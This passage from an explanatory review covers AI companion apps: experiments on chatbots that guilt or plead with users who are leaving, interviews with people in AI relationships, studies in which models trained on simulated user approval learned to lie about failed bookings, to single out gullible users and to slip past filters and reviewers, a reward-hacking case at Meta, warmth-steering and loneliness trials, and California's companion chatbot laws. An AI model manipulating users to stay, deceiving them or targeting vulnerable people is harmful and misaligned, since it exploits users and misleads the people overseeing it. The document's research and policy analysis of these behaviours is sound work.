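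A later experiment with 1,160 people tested only one reply to users who were leaving, a promise of one more thing, after chats of either five or fifteen minutes. The promise worked equally well after both, so it doesn't require much of a relationship. But ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar character is a weak test of attachment, and the experiment didn't test how pleading affects someone who has talked to the same character every night for months.

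### Curiosity, anger and the cost to the company

Participants also rated their curiosity, enjoyment, guilt and anger just after Jessie's reply. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. For curiosity, the calculation is

seconds explained by curiosity = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the number of points by which the reply raised curiosity, and *b* is the number of extra seconds that went with each point, after allowing for which reply people received and how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

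In the later experiment, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 points after a long chat, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The reported 6.2 seconds of extra time attributed to curiosity implies that *b*, the time added per point of curiosity, was about 0.41 seconds. The same reply added 82 seconds in the earlier experiment, so if its total effect was similar here, the curiosity scores explain less than a tenth of it. Participants' messages in the earlier experiment are stronger evidence for curiosity. All the coded participants who were told that Jessie had one more thing to say expressed curiosity, often by asking what it was.

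Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after each of the five replies, but none of the extra time. People corrected the chatbot or complained, then left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Participants reported their feelings after the conversation ended, so people who had stayed may have concluded that they must have been curious. The finding about enjoyment is firmer, because the hook increased staying without making the conversation seem more enjoyable. Both groups rated Jessie slightly above the middle of the scale, so this finding doesn't mean that people disliked the conversation.

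The HBS AI Institute's newer summary of the research, *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. This may help explain why the pleading and restraining replies did worse than the hint. The hint did not measurably raise people's intent to quit, while restraint raised it by 28 points and neediness by 24. People also said they would be more likely to speak badly of a company whose chatbot used these two tactics, and they were more willing to hold it legally responsible.

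These ratings concern an imaginary app that nobody was attached to, and people who say they intend to quit may not do so. But if real customers react similarly, clingy replies are usually bad business for a company that depends on subscriptions, because annoyed subscribers may not renew. They make more sense for a company that sells advertising. Talkie, which relies mostly on adverts, had more than four times Chai's rate of manipulative replies, but five apps are too few to establish a pattern.

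### Sixteen people with an AI partner

Participants in an experiment can leave Jessie without losing anything. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with more at stake, all of whom had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion and ten of whom still were. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts that asked for moments such as a bedtime conversation. The participants used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

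Several participants described characters that acted as if they needed looking after. One man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began reassuring it. A woman had to swear every morning that she loved her companion, which wouldn't believe her. A Replika user had decided to delete the app once her exams were over, but she began to doubt the decision when she and her character said goodbye. She returned years later for the study, and the character told her it had missed her.

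A user of the app BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and that she quickly used up her free messages for the day winning him back, "and then you have to pay for more". Such arguments make money for the company whether or not anyone there planned them.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The category includes older examples, such as pop-ups designed to make people feel bad about declining an offer. The term helps distinguish BIMOBIMO's quarrels from hidden prices. A clear price list would not fix the quarrels, because the user already knew she was paying and wanted to make up with the character.

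The study can't show how common any of this is, because some participants had already posted about their relationships online and they chose which parts of their chats to share. They also reported feeling comforted. One autistic man thought his companion was worth $40 because it seemed to understand his trouble with his family. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it.

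### Why a needy character is hard to leave

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation for why needy characters attract users. Psychologists distinguish attachment, which makes people seek comfort when they are distressed, from caregiving, which makes them give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A companion that only listens appeals to attachment, while one that says it will be lonely also appeals to caregiving, so leaving it means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help.

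The renewal rule from the Replika case can include this second cost. Tom keeps paying if

*v* + *L* + *G* > *p*,

where *G* is what he would pay to avoid hurting Ines and, as before, *v* is the value of next month's conversations, *L* his attachment to her and *p* the price. Suppose the conversations are now worth $6 to him and his attachment has faded to $10. At a price of $20, he cancels. If she begs him not to go and sparing her feelings is worth $5, he pays for another month, although he gets nothing more from it than before.

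*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) begins with the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that predates language models and prompted its owner to look after it. An AI companion can also say that it needs the user, just as the user is leaving.

The experiments with Jessie give De Freitas's theory little support so far. Of the five manipulative replies, the needy ones kept people for the shortest time, and guilt explained none of the effect. The theory can explain this, since people who have known a chatbot for 15 minutes have little reason to care for it. It predicts that pleading will work better as attachment grows, and that people who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people, even after researchers control for how much comfort they seek from it. Nobody has yet tested either prediction. The woman who kept swearing her love fits the theory, but one person's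 account can't show how often this happens.

If the theory is right, a company could keep the parts of a companion that comfort people and remove its pleas for users to stay. De Freitas suggests that auditors check whether each feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave. Older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible to these pleas, and so may teenagers.

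### From a clinging reply to its cause

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". This is a reasonable inference for the screens around the conversation, since Linky chose to put the daily reward on the subscription page and Replika chose to put the companion behind the offer. Rauh and colleagues traced 67 of their 171 signs of human-like design to the interface, which people build deliberately. But 84 came from the model's output, where the cause is harder to identify, and the researchers could not separate the two sources in the other 20.

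A character may try to keep a user from leaving because its developer trained it for engagement or told it in a hidden prompt to keep users talking. Other possible causes are a character card that describes a jealous lover, or training on novels and online role-play, in which lovers rarely part casually. Describing an action between asterisks, such as grabbing someone's arm, is a convention of role-play forums. De Freitas and colleagues list the cause of these replies as an open question.

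In one case from Chen and Hiniker's study, a Character.AI character threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had based the character on one with a mental illness in a book the woman hadn't read. The threat may have come from the character card, but the company still allowed it and could have blocked such a message whatever the card contained.

Two findings in the farewell audit suggest that deliberate optimisation is not the whole explanation. Chai has openly trained its models for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave them. And a company that had tested its farewells carefully would favour promising one more thing, which kept people talking longest with no measurable downside. That tactic appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, while neediness and restraint, which most increased the intent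 to quit, appeared in about a third. Neither finding is conclusive. The team automated its conversations with Chai through the company's programming interface, and those replies may not have gone through the same selection as replies in the app. Companies may also be trying to optimise their farewells but doing it badly.

Flourish's result is useful but doesn't settle the question either. It shows that a companion can accept 200 goodbyes without a single manipulative reply, so clinging isn't an unavoidable product of language models. But Flourish may differ from the others in its model, prompts and characters as well as in its aims. Researchers would have to change one of these at a time:

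| Possible main cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training or selection for engagement | Compare the same model and character before and after the company's engagement training, and with its reply selection on and off | Clinging increases with the training or selection |
| The company's hidden prompt | Keep the model and card, but remove the prompt | Clinging falls |
| The character card | Give the same model a calm character and a possessive one | Clinging depends on the character |
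| Text from the original training | Give the original open-weight model a plain card | It clings before the company has changed anything |

Outsiders can run the last two tests on models they can download, but only the company can provide what the first two require. Even a clear result from the first test would not prove intent, because training for engagement can favour clinging replies without anyone asking for them. To prove intent, investigators would need the company's internal messages and live-test records, which might show that staff noticed the pleading and kept it because people stayed longer.

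Auditors could run another test without the company's help. They could open free and paid accounts, give both the same character, and send the same goodbyes at different times, including just before the free messages run out and just after cancelling a subscription. If the clinging came only from the card or the original training text, the replies should be about equally clingy each time, provided the app always uses the same model. If the character pleads more when the company is about to lose money, someone has probably linked its behaviour to the customer's account.

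## Experiments on models trained for approval or closeness

Researchers who train a model themselves know what goal they gave it, while auditors of a commercial app have to guess why a character acts clingy. The researchers can test whether training on users' approval makes a model behave badly, and they can give people a warmer or colder chatbot and measure how it affects them. Most studies do only one of these, so tracing a training goal's effect on users' loneliness requires combining several studies.

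### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models wrote the opening situations and simulated the users.

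In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. Training then made the chatbot more likely to write highly rated replies and less likely to write badly rated ones, and the next round started from the updated model. Chai's first reward model only chose among replies GPT-J had already written, whereas this kind of training changes what the model writes.

| Scenario | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
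|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
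| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The researchers set up the scenarios so that harmful replies often earned the most approval, and training predictably favoured those replies. The researchers were surprised by how quickly this happened. The procedure found new replies only by chance, and the original model rarely gave harmful ones in most scenarios, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

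### Singling out susceptible users

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the therapy scenario in which only a small share of users did. The descriptions of these susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice.

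A simplified count shows why training favours this. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one conversation, and the 20 susceptible ones approve only of encouragement:

| What the model does | Approval from 980 other users | Approval from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives sound advice | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Always encourages the user | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

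The model can single out vulnerable people without being told to look for them, as long as some clue separates them from the rest. This result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A companion app could supply many such clues, because its memory adds facts from earlier conversations to the prompt.

Behaviour this rare is hard to catch. A reviewer who reads a random 50 of the 1,000 conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none of the 20 harmful ones. Standard tests may also miss it, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattery and easy agreement).

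### Fixes that fell short

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these made up three quarters of the data, but it did better on the public tests. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter the training examples by removing conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the several versions they tried worked best in every scenario. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour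 from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable way to catch harmful advice either. When the researchers asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

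### Do real users teach models the same thing?

One obvious objection is that a model, not a person, gave all of these ratings, and a model playing a gullible user may reward bad advice much more consistently than a gullible person would. The researchers respond that even a tiny share of gullible users is enough. They also cite a study by Wen and others, from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether an answer was correct. This reasonably addresses the number of susceptible users, but it doesn't show that real ones give ratings consistent enough for a model to learn from.

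Meta has since described training on a large number of real conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1, and its stated goal was engagement. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Meta also predicted whether users would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increase in engagement per active user was 19.4%.

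Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, a reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a record, but on internal prompts it did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to score higher with the reward model without becoming more engaging to people, a mild, real-world case of reward hacking. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

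Meta's test results are averages over all users, so they wouldn't reveal whether a model treated a susceptible 2% differently. Nie and colleagues also found that user signals were noisy even after extensive filtering, which makes it harder for a model to learn the habits of a small group. The evidence for targeting therefore still comes from simulations, using models that are now old and small. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but safety training has changed too, so their experiment can't show how common the problem is today.

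### Turning warmth up and down

To learn how a chatbot's warmth affects people, researchers need to vary it while changing as little else as possible. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers. At one layer, the researchers added a list of their own:

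*h*′ = *h* + *λv*.

Here *h* is the model's own list of numbers, *v* is the steering vector, and *λ* is the dose. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but a short example needs only three. If *h* is (2, 1, 0) and *v* is (0.4, −0.2, 0.6), a dose of 0.5 changes *h* to (2.2, 0.9, 0.3), and a dose of −1 changes it to (1.6, 1.2, −0.6). The remaining layers use the changed list as input, so the model writes something different.

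The researchers trained *v* on about 16,000 examples, each with two replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user's life, while the other was formal and distant. Training left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted *v* so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

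This requires access to the model's internals, so Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B. A developer who runs a companion on such a model could adjust its warmth in the same way. A system prompt can also make a chatbot friendly, but users can undo this by asking it to behave differently. When simulated users did so partway through a conversation, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

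As a side effect of steering, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the strongest negative dose tested to 89% at the strongest positive dose. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more flattering, so it can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of five doses, from −1 (the most distant) to 1 (the warmest). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants completed the trial. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

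The table shows how much higher people rated positive doses than negative ones, averaged over the main trial or measured at its end:

| Rating, on a 100-point scale | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
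| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

People most liked, and grew most attached to, the moderately warm version with a dose of 0.5. They found the warmest version less appealing. Customers therefore may not reject manipulative companions that are only moderately warm. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 already behaved as if it had a dose of about 0.28, and that models were becoming warmer each year.

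Memory had little effect on most results, which is surprising given how much effort companion developers put into it. People who had a warm chatbot without memory were more likely to feel that it remembered them than people who had a cold one. A short daily chat for four weeks may also be too little for memory to matter much.

### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it because a person can do one without the other. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but hardly enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same difference between liking and wanting in their participants.

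In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. A short product test would therefore measure a warm model when it is most engaging. Chai's three-hour rankings of new models would probably reflect something closer to the 11-point gap.

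Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about two points a week for everyone, and faster for people with warmer models. Participants also felt less understood over time. After the last session, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues say participants were twice as likely to do this as people who had only one session, but the reported figure is an odds ratio. It implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after one session, so participants were closer to one and a half times as likely to do so.

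The researchers also sorted people by how their ratings changed over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting didn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see a sign of "dependency formation" in the 23% whose wanting rose as their liking fell. They estimate that one more person will follow this pattern for every 23 who get a warm model instead of a cold one. For people who also discuss personal matters, the figure is one in 11. If the first estimate held for a companion app with a million users, a warm model would lead to about 43,000 more such cases than a cold one.

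"Wanting" is too strong a label for this evidence. It was measured by agreement with a single statement about being sad that the week's conversations were over, and most of the rise came in the last week, when the study was about to end. People can be sorry to finish a pleasant, paid routine without being dependent on it, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. But the end of the study was the same for everyone, so it can't explain the stronger finding, which is that warm models produced modestly more sadness than cold ones.

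By the end of the month, the warm models had made no measurable difference, compared with cold ones, to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with other people). For emotional health, the margin of error was only about 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small average benefit or harm would probably have shown up. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm model, but this effect faded over the weeks.

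People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single session, the politics group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations failed to help, more than that they did direct harm, but they didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

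The participants were ordinary adults, and few had used a dedicated companion app. The trial is therefore good evidence of how a friendly chatbot affects the average person, but much weaker evidence of how one affects someone who has spent two hours a day with the same character for years.

### Fifteen minutes of relief

The best evidence that companions help comes from shorter experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes of an activity:

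| Activity | People | Loneliness before (out of 100) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness by about as much as a person did. But the groups were too small to show that the two work equally well, and the person was a stranger who had also signed up for a paid online study. In a review of the research, De Freitas describes another trial in which daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. That comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

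A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why companions help. Three groups talked to GPT-4 with different system prompts, each a few lines of hidden text. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and the unemotional assistant by 2.1, so most of the benefit came from the prompt. A chatbot limited to tasks like sums and unit conversions had no clear effect. People who talked to the companion also felt much more "heard", with an average score of 71 out of 100 compared with 25 for the assistant.

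In a week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of about six points after each day's session. It also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that gradual decline. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

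A six-week trial that De Freitas reviews is more encouraging about lasting benefits. College students given a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who weren't given one. Because the app was designed for wellness, the result may not apply to apps that sell romance.

### A month of ChatGPT and a year of Character.AI

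*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

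Among people who used the chatbot for similar lengths of time, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than a free choice of topic. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that personal conversations increased reliance, because they compared personal conversations with political debates. They also counted taking the chatbot's advice as reliance, which people are more likely to do when discussing their own lives.

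In the best-known result, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Participants largely chose how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused these differences. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group, but every participant had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out the season or the holidays as the cause.

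*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, was observational. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for how people used them initially. People whose use remained high had somewhat lower wellbeing.

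Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people mainly explains this link. Their figures don't support "mainly". They estimate the part of the link that runs through time with people as

*d* × *b* ≈ −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

where *d* is the link between intensive chatbot use and time with people, and *b* is the link between time with people and wellbeing. The remaining direct link is −0.06. It isn't statistically significant, but it is larger, so time with people accounts for only about a quarter of the total. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. Someone who had lost friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot afterwards. And 63% of the original group didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site.

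### How relief and dependence can go together

The short experiments measure how loneliness changes after a conversation, while the longer studies measure how it changes over time, so both sets of results can be true. Suppose Tom's loneliness score is 40 when he opens the app in the evening and 34 after he talks to his AI companion. If it is back to 40 every evening, the conversations give him relief each night but don't reduce his loneliness over the month. That relief also gives him a reason to come back, so he may come to rely on the companion. If he starts skipping evenings with friends to talk to it, his starting score may rise to 45, even though each conversation still lowers it by six points. If a survey asks him just after a conversation, his answers will still suggest that the companion helps.

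Loneliness and heavy use may also feed each other. Suppose every extra point of loneliness makes Tom chat for *b* more minutes a day, and every extra minute makes him *d* points lonelier because he sees fewer people. If a friend moves away and this alone makes him *S* points lonelier, the total increase, once the effects have gone back and forth, is

*S* / (1 − *bd*), provided that *bd* is less than 1.

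With *S* = 10, *b* = 5 and *d* = 0.1, Tom ends up 20 points lonelier and chats for 100 more minutes a day. If *d* is 0, meaning that chatting doesn't add to his loneliness, he ends up 10 points lonelier and chats for 50 more minutes a day. Surveys will find that lonelier people chat more in both cases, so the correlation can't show whether the app did harm. For some people *d* may be negative, because practising with a chatbot gives them the confidence to go out.

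To measure *d*, researchers would have to vary how long people chat, for example by giving some regular users a randomly chosen daily limit and following everyone for several months. They would need to ask about loneliness before and after each day's conversation and include people who are already heavy users. A company that already runs A/B tests, as Chai does, could do this easily.

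## California's companion chatbot law and whom it covers

California began regulating companion chatbots before researchers had settled how much harm they do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*, a roundup by the law firm Kelley Drye, calls it one of the first attempts to directly regulate chatbots that simulate human relationships. Newsom signed a second statute in September 2026 that will replace SB 243's rules for minors.

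### What SB 243 requires

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition is based on what the system can do and doesn't depend on what the maker intended or whether anyone pays.

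The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can't discuss anything beyond the game, and voice-controlled speakers that don't form relationships. The July 2025 version excluded only customer service bots, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

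It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because people use it for work and also confide in it. Eichen and Leong (2026) expect in *Adam's Law* that the definition will cover some general assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that the answer may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether a customer's repeated chats with a bot count as "sustained". McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

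| What an operator must do | When |
|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would take it for one |
| Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to a crisis service | Always |
| Warn that companions may not suit some minors | Always |
| Say that it is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling the user to have sex | If the operator knows the user is a minor |
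| Report its protocols and the number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from July 2027 |

The first duty, to notify users that they are talking to an AI, does little for adults. Someone who downloads an AI girlfriend app already knows this, so the operator may not have to post a notice at all. SB 243 doesn't prohibit a character from claiming to be a real woman. If one did, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would believe it. A site that uses Dating Pro's "in-character" setting could probably comply with a line of text above the chat. A notice also does little about attachment, since the Replika customers who grieved for their companions in 2023 knew that the companions were software.

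The crisis rule is stricter, because an operator without a crisis protocol must keep its chatbot from talking to users. But it is unclear whether an operator breaks the law if its protocol misses an indirect message from a suicidal user. The annual reports won't show much about this, because they give the number of referrals without the number of users. A total of 1,000 referrals could come from 100,000 users or 10 million, and a high total could mean either that many users are in danger or that the filter is sensitive.

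Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. $1,000 would pay for more than eight years of a Character.AI subscription. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company knows a user is 15 and sends no break reminders during a nine-hour chat, a court could find three violations or one.

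### Who counts as an operator

The law defines an operator as anyone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to someone in California. It defines that term as a platform that lets users engage with companion chatbots, but doesn't define "platform" itself. It sets no minimum revenue or number of users.

| Party | Is it an operator? | What a court might have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A company selling a companion, such as Luka or Chai | Yes | Little, unless its product is a general assistant |
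| A small site running free software | Yes, even if it charges nothing | Whether a server shared with a few friends is a "platform" |
| A developer who publishes only code or weights | Probably not | Whether offering a download makes a platform "available" |
| A person running a companion at home | No, if nobody else uses it | Whether a company that supplies the model over the internet is an operator |

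The small site can't pass its duties to whoever wrote the software. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads "operator" as any entity that deploys the chatbot, and advises businesses that they may need to amend their contracts with the vendors who built it. Someone who puts a16z's free kit online has no such contract and must add the crisis handling the kit lacks.

A court would probably decide that the law covers running services, not developers who only release software such as SillyTavern. Most of the duties make sense only for an operator with some control over a running service. For example, an operator must refer suicidal users to a helpline and count the referrals, which SillyTavern's developers can't do on a stranger's computer. The argument for covering developers rests on the word "available", because SillyTavern lets people talk to companions and its developers make it available to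 any Californian who downloads it.

Someone who publishes only weights has an even better defence. A file of parameters has no interface and can't answer anyone until somebody runs it, so it doesn't yet meet the definition of a companion chatbot. A ready-made companion such as airi comes much closer to meeting it. The 2026 statute makes airi harder to defend, because that law's definition of operator drops the word "platform" and covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available.

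Tom runs Ines on his own computer and makes her available only to himself. If he lets his 14-year-old niece talk to her, the 2026 statute, read literally, might require him to write a risk assessment first, though the legislature is very unlikely to have intended that.

Tom's position is less clear if he connects SillyTavern to a rented model. The supplier's model generates every reply, though the supplier can argue that it sells general text generation and that Tom built the companion. But the law's definition depends on what a system can do, and suppliers know that many customers use their models for role-play.

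### A nine-year-old on PolyBuzz

In *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, Barmann (2026) describes an early lawsuit under the law. Nadeze Connelly, a California mother, sued Google and PolyBuzz's maker, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, in Los Angeles in December 2026. She alleges that a YouTube advert led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, although the girl's YouTube account was linked to a child under 13. According to the suit, the girl indicated early in the chat that she was under 13, and a character posing as a classmate later described having sex with her. The companies had not commented when Barmann wrote.

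The suit alleges negligence, a defective product and a violation of California's chatbot law. The 2026 statute isn't in force yet, so the chatbot-law claim presumably rests on SB 243, whose rules for minors apply only if the operator *knows* the user is a minor. Cloud Whale could argue that no employee read the girl's message. Connelly could reply that the company's software received the message and used it to write the next line. If only an employee's knowledge counts, a company that never looks at its chats has fewer duties than one that does.

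The rule on sexual content is also narrow, covering only images and "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". A character that narrates sex with a child might not break it, although Connelly's lawyers could argue that describing what the child is doing amounts to an instruction. Her other claims don't depend on this phrase, because SB 243 leaves duties under other laws intact.

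Google may not count as an operator, even though its app store makes PolyBuzz available in the everyday sense. The law refers to chatbots on an operator's own platform, and Cloud Whale runs the conversations. If app stores were operators, Google would need a crisis protocol for every companion app it lists.

### What changes in 2027

Governor Newsom signed the second statute, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, along with other child-protection bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. This requirement removes most of the dispute over whether an operator knew a user was a child.

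Adam's Law appears to leave a gap between two sets of rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own rules for children start on 1 July. On a literal reading, neither set will apply for the 181 days in between. The crisis protocol and other laws on negligence and sexual material will still apply, but the break reminder will not be required until the new safeguards begin.

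From July, a child's account will by default have no memory of earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot.

Earlier versions of the law were stricter. Deleted passages in the CalMatters (2026) legislative database show that one version imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and let families seek punitive damages. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also describes an "ephemeral mode" that would have deleted conversations within 48 hours. The final text doesn't define such a mode.

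### Whether the laws touch the revenue

SB 243 contains nothing about subscriptions, advertising, retention or the training of models. The bill as first proposed would have limited "addictive engagement patterns", according to techyes' *California chatbot bill child safety*, but the phrase isn't in the enacted text. The three-hour reminder is the only rule about time. Chai's typical session lasts 90 minutes, so it would end well before the reminder was due.

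Adam's Law does restrict several ways of making money from attachment, but only when the user is a child. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop characters from simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on them for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. Characters also may not solicit gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Some of the practices that researchers found in companion apps fall under these rules and others don't:

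| Practice | Under Adam's Law, with a child |
|---|---|
| Nomi's character pleads, "Wait, please don't go!" | Probably restricted, because characters may not discourage breaks |
| A character claims to have feelings | Restricted |
| BIMOBIMO's character starts a quarrel that uses up the free messages | Unclear, since the character picks the fight but the app asks for the money |
| A large "subscribe" button sits beside a tiny X | No specific rule, because the ban on dark patterns covers only the law's safety features and controls |
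| Linky sells randomly drawn cards | No specific rule, though the risk assessment must consider financial harm |

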